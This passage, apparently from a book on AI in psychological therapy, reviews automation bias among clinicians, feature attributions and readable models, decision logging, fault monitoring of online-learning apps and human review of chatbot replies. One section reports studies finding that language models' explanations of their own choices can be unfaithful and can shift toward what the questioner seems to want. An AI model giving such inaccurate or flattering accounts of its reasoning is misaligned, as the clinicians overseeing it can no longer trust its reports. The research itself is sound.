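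The raters correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the model's. Clinicians can therefore often guess the source of a transcript without being told, and those in Limbic's study may have done so. If they did, their opinions of AI could have raised or lowered the scores they gave.

The study didn't send drafts to patients or have therapists edit them, so it can't show whether drafting saves time or improves treatment. The therapists took a median of 18 minutes to write each reply, so drafts could save them a lot of time. But Lamm and colleagues cite a study of drafted messages in general medicine that found no reduction in the time spent on each message, perhaps because reading and revising a draft also takes time. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. For example, a therapist with 30 drafts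 to approve may correct a spelling mistake but miss that a reply encourages avoidance.

### What a clinician can see

When replies reach the patient without a therapist's approval, the clinician's main evidence is the transcript. Limbic says that clinicians review session content and receive safety alerts in its telephone service, Unpacked. A transcript records everything the patient and the software said to each other, which is enough to show that a reply was careless or that an exercise did not suit the patient. It does not include the software's hidden instructions or the replies that the software blocked.

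A log of intermediate judgements can help a therapist see where a session went wrong. For example, if the log shows that a classifier detected low mood and the system then selected an activity plan, a therapist who knows that the real problem is avoidance can spot the mistake. Systems that select a named move before each reply could keep a similar log, which would let the therapist check whether the reply matches the move. The model might select "challenge a belief", for instance, but produce a reply that only contains another question.

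Such labels are imprecise. When five psychologists used the ten moves to label the same human sessions, their average agreement was 0.63, where 1 is perfect. For challenging a belief, it was only 0.34. A log also records the label a classifier assigned but not the reason for it.

Suppose a clinician asks the model why it suggested a breathing exercise, and the answer is that the patient had mentioned a tight chest. The model produces this answer the same way it produces any other text, by calculating likely words from the conversation so far. The answer describes a good reason for suggesting the exercise, but the actual cause might have been a classifier's output or a line in the hidden instructions.

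According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a model can give different explanations when it receives the same input twice, and it may also shift an explanation toward what the person asking seems to want. A supervisor who asks, "Was it because of the tight chest?" may well get a yes. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models' reports about their own condition, such as a statement that they are uncertain, shifted when the wording around a task changed, even though the models' situation stayed the same.

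In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested whether the facts a language model cites for an answer affect that answer. They gave six models 150 questions based on US medical licensing exams and asked for the clinical facts behind each answer. They then deleted these facts one at a time and asked again. In one case, about a newborn with several abnormalities, a model cited both a heart defect and the mother's substance use. Its answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect but not when they removed the substance use. Across all the questions, only 23.3% of the cited facts changed the answer when removed.

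The other 76.7% of reasons weren't necessarily false. If a question contains three clues that each point to the same diagnosis, deleting any one of them may not change the model's answer, even if it used all three. Easy questions tend to contain more clues, which could also explain why cited facts mattered less when the answer was correct (21%) than when it was wrong (40%).

Chance affects the result in the opposite direction, because some of the changes after a deletion may have been random. When the researchers repeated questions without deleting anything, the models gave the same answer in about 88% of runs on average. The study also used exam questions and fairly small or old models, so the percentage could be quite different for a current model in a therapy session. Whatever the exact percentage, an answer can be correct and its explanation complete even though the stated reasoning did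 not produce the answer, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves help people predict what the models will do. That would make an explanation useful even if it left out part of the cause of the model's behavior. If a model's explanation is that it suggests breathing exercises to patients with a tight chest, and it usually does, a therapist can plan for that.

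A stated reason is therefore best treated as a guess to test. For the breathing exercise, a tester could run the same conversation 20 times with the tight chest mentioned and 20 times without it. The repeats are needed because the model's word choice is partly random. If the model suggests the exercise 14 times with the symptom and 13 times without it, the symptom probably had little to do with the suggestion. If the count drops from 14 to 2, the stated reason is much more believable. Most clinicians could not run this test because it requires the hidden instructions and the same version of the model. The supplier would have to run it or give the service access.

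## Do explanations help clinicians spot a wrong recommendation?

When a model predicts outcomes from questionnaire scores and personal details, its predictions are easier to explain than a language model's replies, because software can calculate how much each score or detail changed the prediction. Researchers disagree about whether seeing these calculations helps a therapist notice a wrong prediction.

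### What an explanation can contain

Suppose a program recommends high-intensity therapy for any patient whose predicted PHQ-9 score at the end of guided self-help is 12 or more. It predicts a score of 13 for a new patient who has a starting score of 18, is unemployed and rates her hopes for treatment at 7 out of 10.

The most direct explanation is a model simple enough to read. In this invented case, the formula is 3.25 plus half the starting score, plus 2.5 if the patient is unemployed, minus a quarter of the expectations rating. The therapist can check by hand that 3.25 + 9 + 2.5 − 1.75 = 13. A short decision tree or a table of points could be read and checked in the same way.

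A feature attribution for the same prediction would start from the average, here 10. Unemployment adds 2 points, initial severity adds 1.5 and high expectations subtract 0.5, which again makes 13.

Software can also show similar past patients, as the Trier Treatment Navigator does, though it can match them only on recorded information. These groups are also small, so if six of the ten most similar patients did badly in self-help, the true rate for such patients could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

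The program could also give a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change in the data that would alter the recommendation. If the patient had started at 15 instead of 18, the formula would have predicted 11.5 and the program would have recommended self-help. That 3-point difference is half of what counts as a reliable change, so it could be measurement error. The therapist learns that the recommendation was a close call, which the attribution didn't show.

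### Why a job might not lower the score

The 2 points for unemployment are relative to the average patient. The formula adds 2.5 points for anyone unemployed. If 20% of past patients were unemployed, the average prediction already includes 0.5 of those points, which leaves 2. In a service where 60% were unemployed, the average prediction would be 11 and unemployment would add only 1. The patient's predicted score would be the same, but unemployment would look half as important.

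More complicated models need an extra step, because the effect of one detail can depend on another. A common method, Shapley values, adds the patient's details one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes to the prediction. If unemployment raises the prediction by 1 point when added before severity and by 3 points when added after, its contribution is 2 points. Twenty details can be added in more than two quintillion orders, so software usually avoids calculating every one.

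The model has learned only that unemployed patients tended to finish with higher scores, not that a job would lower the patient's score. Perhaps years of depression had led many of them to lose their jobs and had also made self-help less effective. If the model has no information about how long people have been ill, unemployment partly stands in for it. If the patient finds work next week, the formula's prediction drops to 10.5, but she has been ill for just as long, and her actual result may be no better. A job could help her in other ways, but showing that would take a trial that gives patients help finding work.

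An attribution is more useful for finding mistakes in the data. If the therapist knows that the patient is on maternity leave, the 2 points for unemployment will look wrong and someone can correct the record. It won't help with facts the model never received. For example, a patient who reads poorly may struggle with a self-help workbook, but the attribution won't show this if the formula doesn't include reading ability.

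### Readable models or better tests?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that nobody should use an unreadable model, or black box, for a high-stakes decision if a readable one would work as well. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation added to a black box is a second, simpler model of the first. If the simpler model always matched the black box, it could replace it, but if they match in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which. She also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and diagnosis.

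Research on therapy choice partly supports her argument, since only starting severity proved reliable for internet CBT and the more flexible of the 2020 Sheffield models overfitted. A service would probably lose little by using a formula that fits on one page. Her argument applies less well to software that interprets speech or free text, and nobody can offer a therapist a readable version of a large language model.

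A formula can be easy to read and still be wrong. The therapist can see the 2.5 points for unemployment, but she can't tell from the formula whether that figure is right for her clinic's patients. Defenders of readable models can reply that these models need testing too, but that readers will at least notice a rule that makes no clinical sense.

Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and her colleagues Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations of individual outputs give false reassurance. One example is a heat map marking the part of a chest X-ray that most influenced a model. The marked area may contain both a sign of pneumonia and something irrelevant, so the doctor has to guess which one influenced the model, and will probably assume it was the sign of pneumonia. A therapist who reads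 that unemployment added 2 points can just as easily make up a reason, such as lost routine and isolation. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough testing, including on patients from other places. They think explanations are useful mainly to developers and auditors looking for faults across many outputs.

There are good replies to this as well. A test measures a model's accuracy over many patients, so it can't reveal that this patient's employment status was recorded wrongly, whereas an attribution might. A service may also have to use a model before anyone has tested it on patients like its own. The problem with the heat map is smaller for a readable model, because the formula is the actual calculation, but the therapist could still invent the same story about unemployment from it.

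Rudin and Ghassemi both distrust explanations added afterwards to a black-box model, so they agree more than their titles suggest. They differ on how much a clinician gains from seeing how a model works, and experiments can help to settle this question.

Such experiments have to distinguish persuasive explanations, which make clinicians accept more recommendations whether right or wrong, from informative ones, which help them tell the two apart. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and clinicians accept 70% of both the right and the wrong ones, so they follow 56 right recommendations and 14 wrong ones. A persuasive explanation might raise both acceptance rates to 90%, so they would follow 72 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones. An informative explanation might raise acceptance of right recommendations to 90% and lower acceptance of wrong ones to 40%, so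 they would follow 72 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones. The persuasive explanation could still improve treatment if the program is generally better than the clinicians, but they would catch fewer of its errors.

### The antidepressant experiment

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested explanations on 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose a drug in 17 fictitious patient cases. Five cases came without a recommendation. For the other 12, the researchers chose a recommendation themselves and made it appear to come from a machine learning model. Eight of these were correct and four were wrong.

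Five experienced specialists rated 24 antidepressants for each patient. A clinician scored 1 for choosing a drug the specialists considered a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one. One of the wrong recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease linked to high blood pressure, although guidelines prefer other drugs for such patients. The case description included the heart disease, so an attentive clinician could have spotted the problem.

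Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others had a placebo explanation, which stated only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnostic codes. Feature-based explanations listed four details from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The last type gave rules of thumb from two specialists, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

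The table shows average scores. Clinicians who chose without a recommendation scored 0.357.

| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

A clinician who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667 on those 12 cases, but clinicians averaged 0.356, almost exactly what they scored without recommendations. Correct recommendations raised scores by 0.027, which could be due to chance, and wrong ones lowered them by 0.058, which was unlikely to be due to chance. There were two correct recommendations for every wrong one, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Even if nine in ten recommendations had been correct and clinicians had reacted in the same way, their average would have risen by only about 0.02.

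None of the explanations made clinicians significantly better at using correct advice. When the advice was wrong, only the feature-based explanation brought scores significantly below those of clinicians choosing alone. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that short, simple explanations may encourage over-reliance. That may be true, but their data don't establish that the feature-based explanation was worse than no explanation, because the difference in scores (0.262 with it, 0.298 without) could easily be due to chance.

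Rules of thumb had the highest score when the advice was wrong, though this too could be chance. If the difference is real, a plausible reason is that the rules of thumb gave clinicians knowledge about drugs that they could use to check the recommendation, while the list of four details came from the patient's own history and made the recommendation look tailored.

Clinicians' confidence did not indicate whether they had chosen well. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 3.67 without a recommendation, 3.65 with a correct one and 3.62 with a wrong one. But they rated wrong recommendations slightly less helpful than correct ones (3.40 against 3.52), so some may have sensed a problem.

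Knowing about machine learning did not help either. Clinicians who were extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all. But the more familiar clinicians seem to have dismissed good advice as well as bad, since they tended to be slightly less accurate. They also tended to be slightly more confident.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Clinicians who picked a merely fair drug every time would have scored 0.5, so an average of 0.357 is surprisingly low for people with about ten years of prescribing experience. They may have disagreed with the specialists, or some may have rushed. The researchers recruited them through social media over two days and gave each a $20 gift card. They also presented every recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians couldn't learn how far to trust any of them,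 as a therapist who uses the same program for a year can.

### Newer experiments

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the mistakes caused by automation bias into commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Jacobs and colleagues tested only commission errors. Explanations are poorly suited to preventing omission errors, because a program that explains only its alerts gives the therapist no explanation when it misses a patient.

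*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that comes closer to everyday work in mental health, although it concerns autism diagnosis, not treatment. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, two of them with software called ADIS. ADIS uses a language model to label sentences in a child's records that match the official criteria for autism, and underlines them so that users can check each one. It then counts the matches and suggests a diagnosis using a rule that anyone can read.

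Participants were right in 57% of the cases with ADIS and 67% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the program's suggestion was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right two-thirds of the time and trainees were never right, though the published percentages imply that trainees made only about four decisions with a wrong suggestion. Confidence was high whether the suggestion was right or wrong. The result fits the 2021 finding that wrong advice does harm, and suggests that being able to see the evidence behind a suggestion may not protect inexperienced staff.

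Wrong advice has had a much larger effect in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment had no chance to develop this trust, which may be one reason wrong advice affected them less. If so, a program that is usually right could be riskier when it is wrong.

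Other studies have found less automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make the bias more common, but seemed to make it more severe. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker where experts did realistic tasks. A therapist who knows the patient and is responsible for the result may therefore be harder to mislead than these experiments suggest.

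Psychiatrists may even be too suspicious of AI. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists rated summaries of clinical notes about a patient with depression. They gave lower ratings when they believed AI had written the summary than when they believed another psychiatrist had, whether or not the information was correct. Like the clinicians who ignored most drug recommendations, they were reacting to the source as well as the content. Trusting or distrusting all AI output doesn't help a clinician tell which outputs are wrong.

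The 2021 finding that wrong advice can mislead clinicians has therefore held up, but the size of the effect varies widely. There is less new evidence on whether explanations help, particularly for therapy. *SimClinician* (2025), which presents a simulator for studying how psychologists work with AI, notes that little research has examined when mental health clinicians override a system or defer to it.

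The effort of disagreeing may matter as much as the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra work. Services sometimes add such work unintentionally. A busy therapist has a reason to accept the software's advice if accepting takes one click but overruling requires a written justification. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove this imbalance.

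Developers can also hide predictions when the model is unsure. According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), this reduces the overall harm from automation bias but leads clinicians to miss more cases (false negatives). Clinicians may take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

### Confidence in everyday use

Interviews with people who use these tools are often more encouraging than the experiments, but they mostly don't measure whether explanations help clinicians spot a wrong recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence for Psychological Treatment Selection* (Lees, 2025) reports interviews with 12 clinicians and 7 patients in TherapyMatch-D, the pilot trial of the Sheffield model. Six of the clinicians and four of the patients had received the model's recommendations, and the others were in the comparison group.

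Five of the six clinicians said the program made them more confident in their decisions. They found it quick to use, and several said it encouraged them to explain both therapies instead of only the one they had in mind, which benefits patients by giving them more say in the choice. Patients who had received recommendations also tended to become more hopeful about therapy, which may help them stick with it, but a wrong recommendation could make them just as hopeful.

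The interviews can't show whether the choices were better, and some comments suggest how confidence could lead clinicians to miss a mistake. When its predictions for the two therapies are close, the program's output is "either". One clinician took this as confirmation that both could be equally helpful and that the choice could hardly go wrong. But "either" doesn't mean that the therapies are likely to work. A patient with a 20% chance of improving in either therapy would get the same answer as one with a 70% chance in either.

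Another clinician compared the program to an extra supervision session, and said that patients could now go straight onto the waiting list without the usual meeting about their case. Skipping the meeting saves patients time, but it also removes a chance for a colleague to question the choice. A third clinician pointed out that the program has no information about whether a patient has already tried CBT and disliked it, or would struggle with homework. A therapist who knew these things could catch a wrong recommendation.

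Lees invited only clinicians who had used the program with at least one patient, so her study excluded any who had avoided it altogether. One of her supervisors, Jaime Delgadillo, helped develop the model.

Clinicians were more divided about TREAT, a Dutch decision aid for psychosis that bases its recommendations on treatment guidelines, not machine learning. Roebroek, Bruins and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative analysis of clinicians' perspectives*, interviewed 13 psychiatrists and nurse practitioners with an average of 17 years' experience in psychosis care. Eight found TREAT beneficial and five did not. All agreed the recommendations were sound in themselves, but some recommendations did not suit the patient or repeated treatments that had already failed. More than half of the clinicians said their team could not provide some of the recommended treatments.

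The recommendations changed few decisions. These clinicians knew the guidelines and their patients well, so they could tell when advice did not apply. Supporters of readable models hope clinicians will do this, but the same knowledge meant that they often learned little from TREAT's recommendations. Many valued its graphs of the patient's scores more. The study can't show whether the clinicians were right to reject the advice they did. One also felt under pressure to follow recommendations even though they were optional.

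Staff with less time and experience may find it harder to question a prediction. *Designing Human-Centered AI for Mental Health*, by Thieme, Hanratty and colleagues, describes how researchers from Microsoft and the internet CBT company SilverCloud planned a display for practitioners who support patients online. Their model uses a patient's first three sets of scores to predict whether they will improve reliably. The researchers told 13 NHS staff that the model was right 87% of the time and showed them mock-ups of the display. At that accuracy, a practitioner with 30 patients would see about four wrong predictions and have no way of knowing which they were.

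The staff wanted a prediction they could understand at a glance, and said they had no time for detailed explanations. Some worried that colleagues under pressure, especially new ones, would accept the output without thinking. One said they would trust an accurate prediction over their own intuition unless they had a really good reason not to. Staff were also impressed that the model had learned from tens of thousands of past patients. The review *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that several authors similarly fear that clinicians will treat a black box as an authority because of the amount of data behind it.

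One mock-up compared the patient with others who had similar scores. Some staff said this made the prediction feel more solid and gave a reason for it. Others saw it as a way of ranking practitioners, or objected that patients shouldn't have to fit in with everyone else. The staff who liked it described it as a reason to believe the prediction, not as a way to find out whether it was wrong. A comparison can also help a therapist spot a wrong prediction, but only if the therapist has time to ask how the similar patients differ from this one.

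Thieme and colleagues showed the prediction on a simple scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", with percentages in a drop-down menu. They put it on the same page as the patient's scores over time so that practitioners would see it alongside other evidence, and they recommend training staff to treat it as one piece of information among several. They left out advice on what to do next because they wanted practitioners to look into the reasons themselves.

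Most of the staff said that if the model predicted a poor outcome, they would ask what was going wrong. They also thought an occasional false prediction would do little harm, because they would keep monitoring the patient. But one practitioner admitted that seeing a prediction of a poor outcome after three sessions might make her wonder whether there was any point in trying harder. If a practitioner gives up on a patient because of a false prediction, the patient may well fail to improve, and the prediction will then look correct in the service's records.

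## How can clinicians check a system whose behaviour changes?

A service can find a mistake like that one only if its records show what the software predicted and what the practitioner did next. These records matter even more when the software changes during use.

### What to record about each decision

In an earlier example, a system that learns online had a 52% chance of giving a patient a therapist call on Monday and a 65% chance on Wednesday. The chance rose because a message to someone else had failed on Tuesday. Suppose the patient got a call on Wednesday, and six weeks later a supervisor asks why. The supervisor would need a record like this one.

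| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Updated on Tuesday night, with successes in 6 of 10 calls and 3 of 6 messages |
| Inputs | Her questionnaire answers, exactly as the system received them |
| Probability of each action | Call 65%, message 35% |
| Random seed | The starting number that lets someone repeat the random draw |
| Output | 15-minute call |
| What the therapist did | Rang a day late and talked for 25 minutes because she sounded low |

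For a locked model, the version, inputs, output and therapist's response are enough.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that stored nearly all of this. The researchers also kept the raw sensor readings behind each reward and every change to the code. They warn that some values are hard to work out afterwards. For example, if an operating system update forces engineers to change the code halfway through the trial, they may be unable to recalculate the earlier probabilities.

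The probabilities show whether the system strongly favoured one option or chose almost at random. They also help a service judge how well each option works. Suppose 50 patients are struggling and 50 are doing well. The system sends a recorded message to struggling patients with a probability of 20% and to the others with a probability of 80%, so 10 struggling patients and 40 others get one. If 3 of the 10 and 28 of the 40 have a good week, the success rate is 62%, but this figure is misleading because most of the messages went to people who were already doing well. To estimate what would happen if everyone got a message, researchers count the good weeks among the patients in each group who got one, then divide by that group's probability of getting one. That gives 3/0.2 + 28/0.8 = 50 good weeks among 100 patients, or 50%.

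The record should include how the therapist responded to the software's advice, because the patient's care depends on both. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends recording how the software presented its advice, how clinicians could override it and how long they took to respond. If an entry shows only that the software recommended a call and the therapist made one, a reviewer can't tell whether the therapist had already decided to call.

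### Catching faults while the system runs

Developers can test a locked model before release. A system that learns online keeps updating its policy while patients use it, so developers can't test every later version in advance and someone has to monitor the system as it runs. Trella and colleagues use the term "algorithm fidelity" for the requirements that the algorithm must not harm the people in the trial and must leave data that researchers can analyse afterwards.

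They developed their monitoring for Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Oralytics learns in a similar way to the texting systems described earlier, though it is not a psychological treatment. Its algorithm uses Thompson sampling to decide twice a day whether to send a prompt, and it updates every Sunday using everyone's results. The reward is brushing quality minus a penalty for sending so many prompts that people stop responding to them.

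The researchers rank faults by severity:

- Red faults harm participants' experience or the data. Examples are far too many or too few prompts, or a failure to save information. Engineers have to respond immediately.
- Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising properly, for instance because sensor data are missing. Engineers get an automatic email but have more time, because a fallback takes over.
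- Green faults need documentation so that researchers can allow for them in their analysis.

Oralytics had fallbacks, which are procedures fixed in advance for when something fails. Every morning, it prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, and a phone that couldn't fetch the new schedule used the last one it had. If the algorithm couldn't read the information it needed to make a schedule, it gave each prompt a 50% chance of being sent. If someone's data were missing or garbled, it stored them but did not learn from them.

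The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 people and needed all three fallbacks. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list the faults in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. The algorithm's software went down twice, once with 23 people in the trial and once with 24, and their phones kept using older schedules. Three failures to read the database left a total of seven people with random prompts. App data did not arrive for one person on six days and for another on two. One cause was that, as more people joined, the algorithm requested data more often than the central software allowed. A therapy service that expands quickly could have the same problem.

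By spring 2024, the researchers had found no red faults in the algorithm, which is reassuring, but this result depends partly on how they ranked faults. Staff once noticed on their dashboard that only a few participants had prompts scheduled. The central software had not waited long enough for the schedules and had sent blank ones to some phones. People missed their prompts, but Trella and colleagues ranked the fault as green, apparently because the algorithm itself was working. Another engineering fault corrupted the saved data of 7 of the 79 participants, so the researchers could not use it.

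*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem of ranking in MiWaves, a trial of an app that helps people aged 18 to 25 cut down on cannabis. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants but didn't update the algorithm's list, so some people got the treatment it had chosen for someone else. The teams fixed this within a day and ranked it as yellow. The mix-up probably did little harm, because the treatment was either a prompt or no prompt. In psychotherapy, giving one patient an exercise meant for another patient's trauma would be a serious incident.

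A therapy service would therefore need its own ranking and its own fallbacks. A 50% chance of a prompt is a reasonable fallback for toothbrushing, but if the software fails, a patient who is rapidly getting worse should get a call from a therapist. Zhao adds that firm clinical limits should not be enforced only through large penalties in the reward, because an algorithm can offset a penalty with gains elsewhere.

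Software can also run as designed while patients do badly. Zhao therefore recommends monitoring outcomes, overall and for particular groups, along with how often the system picks each action and how often clinicians overrule it. If the share of patients who get recorded messages rises from 30% to 60% in a month, a supervisor should find out why. Patients may have improved, or someone may have raised the cost the system assigns to therapist time.

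### Has the system really adapted to the patient?

A supplier might show a therapist a graph in which the system has favoured evening messages for one patient for three months. Chance can produce this pattern as well as learning. Each day's estimate uses all the earlier data, so a lucky first fortnight can keep the estimate in favour of evening messages for weeks.

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (*Did we personalize?*, 2023) tested for this by resampling, which here means rerunning the algorithm many times in a simulated trial where there is nothing to learn. They applied the test to HeartSteps, an app for people with high blood pressure that could suggest physical activity up to five times a day. Each user had a separate algorithm.

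Among the 63 users with enough data, the researchers found 18 whose estimates pointed the same way at least 90% of the time. Suggestions seemed to help 17 of them but not the other one. The researchers then simulated a version of each user that behaved like the real one, except that suggestions made no difference. They ran the algorithm on these simulated users 500 times and repeated the count.

About 20% of the simulated trials had a more extreme count than 18, so the total is weak evidence of personalisation. But no simulation had as many as 17 users whom suggestions seemed to help. By chance, the simulations mostly produced users whom suggestions seemed not to help, and each produced more of them than the real trial did. So much of the apparent benefit for the 17 is probably real. When Ghosh and colleagues tested the 18 users individually, 13 had patterns that chance was unlikely to explain.

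Even so, learning that suggestions nearly always help someone achieves little more than a fixed rule to keep sending them. Learning when to send them is more useful. For 39 of 60 users, the estimates consistently depended on how much the person's activity at that time of day had varied over the past week, and no simulation produced a number close to that. The designers had also expected app use to matter, but the test gave no sign that the algorithm had learned anything from it.

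Trella and colleagues ran this test on Oralytics for 16 situations. The algorithm seems to have learned that a prompt helps in the evening if someone has been brushing for only about 28 seconds, has had few prompts and didn't open the app the day before. It also seems to have learned that a prompt doesn't help in the morning if someone already brushes for about 100 seconds, has had more prompts and opened the app the day before. For people who brushed poorly in the morning despite several prompts, the estimates also rose over the trial, but simulations with no real effect produced the same pattern.

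The test depends on the quality of its simulated users, which the researchers build from the trial's own data. It also can't show that anyone's health improved. The method of Ghosh and colleagues works only for algorithms that choose partly at random, which rules out LinUCB, the algorithm originally planned for the veterans' pain programme. Clinicians can't run the test themselves, but they can ask a supplier how often the system would look this personalised if its messages made no difference. The supplier can answer only if it has kept full decision records.

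The Oralytics simulations also compared two ways of learning. Simulated users brushed for an average of 69.7 seconds when the algorithm pooled everyone's results and 69.4 seconds when it learned separately for each person. If the gap were this small in a therapy programme, a service might choose separate learning, because one patient's results would then not change another patient's treatment.

### When a successful alert spoils the next model

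Updating a model can make it worse even when the software has no faults. Suppose a locked model flags 1,000 patients whose treatment has a 60% risk of failing. Their therapists respond to the alerts, and treatment fails for only 400. If the developers then retrain the model on these records, the new model predicts a 40% risk for similar patients.

If the service sends an alert only when the predicted risk is at least 50%, the alerts stop. Therapists get no warning about the next 1,000 such patients, and treatment fails for 600 of them, 200 more than before. Retraining on those records would raise the predicted risk to 60% again and restart the alerts, and the cycle could repeat.

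The risk is 40% when therapists get alerts and 60% when they don't, and the service needs the 60% figure to decide whether to send an alert. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from general medicine. The QRISK3 model predicts a patient's risk of heart disease over ten years, and a high score may lead a doctor to prescribe statins. If the statins work, a model retrained on these patients will underestimate the risk for others like them.

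This effect can make a good model look bad even before anyone retrains it. A manager who compares the 600 predicted failures with the actual 400 may decide that the model overpredicts failure and switch it off.

The developers could avoid the problem by never retraining the model, but it would usually become less accurate as patients, staff and treatments change.

They could also take account of what therapists did. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) proposes modelling the effect of using the software, so that developers can estimate what the risk would be without it. For alerts, this would mean recording each therapist's response. This is difficult because, as in the Trier trial, therapists choose when to respond. Suppose they act on 800 of the 1,000 alerts and ignore 200 because they know that those patients are doing better than their scores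 suggest. If treatment fails for 340 of the 800 (42.5%) and 60 of the 200 (30%), acting on an alert would appear to increase the risk in a simple model.

Recording how clinicians respond to a score is also hard. Chislett and colleagues note that most UK healthcare settings lack the digital systems for it, and that nobody can say exactly how much a score influenced a decision. The Karolinska trial shows that a clinic can at least require therapists to record when they leave treatment unchanged despite a warning.

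Chislett and colleagues prefer a hold-out set. The service withholds the model's scores for some patients, so their clinicians treat them as they would have without the model. Developers then retrain the model only on data from these patients.

In the example, suppose the service keeps the model accurate by withholding alerts for 100 of the 1,000 high-risk patients, chosen at random. Treatment will fail for about 60 of them instead of 40, which is 20 extra failures. The developers will get an estimate of 60%, with a confidence interval from about 50% to 70%, enough to show that the risk is still well above 40%. Withholding alerts for only 25 patients would cause about 5 extra failures, but the interval would widen to between 41% and 79%.

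A hold-out set is most useful when alerts prevent many failures, because retraining then distorts the model most, but that is also when withholding alerts is hardest to justify. The small average effects of feedback suggest that alerts prevent few failures. If so, withholding some of them does little harm, but there is also less need to, since retraining doesn't distort the model much.

How the service chooses the patients also matters. Drawing individuals at random gives the best data but gives them no choice. A service could randomise whole clinics instead, so that each clinician can use all the information available there, but a patient's care would then depend on where they live. Asking for volunteers respects patients' wishes, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the retrained model may be less accurate for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues add that even a patient's consent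 may not justify withholding a score if doing so could cause direct harm.

A therapy service could reduce the risk to patients by delaying alerts for two weeks instead of withholding them altogether, and by leaving the questionnaire scores visible. It should never withhold alerts about suicidal thoughts. Trials can also supply data on patients whose therapists got no prediction. The Karolinska clinic already has such records for high-risk patients in its trial's comparison group.

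### Who reads the conversations?

When a language model conducts the therapy, a clinician can check its replies only by reading them or by having some way to find the ones that matter. Few research teams have checked a chatbot's replies as thoroughly as the team that built Therabot, which was trained on CBT transcripts selected by experts. Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot in a 2025 trial. *The Digital Mirror* reports that the trial included 210 people and offered a month of treatment.

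*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies. Staff stepped in 13 times to correct inappropriate content, such as medical advice. They may also have contacted participants for other reasons, so the total number of interventions may be higher. The trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, so a clinic that treated such patients would probably have to step in more often.

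Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of mental health chatbots, and most reported no human monitoring during use. Only two had a formal process for recording harmful events, and none defined what counted as one. The lack of reported harm in the others is therefore weak evidence that their chatbots were safe. One chatbot, HopeBot, responded to simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care.

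Some studies may have monitored conversations without reporting it, and the review includes few commercial products. Conversely, studies that report human support may not have monitored conversations. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, a meta-analysis, counts 18 studies with some human support and 8 with fully autonomous chatbots. The support included teacher supervision, and a teacher who helps students use a chatbot does not necessarily read its messages to them.

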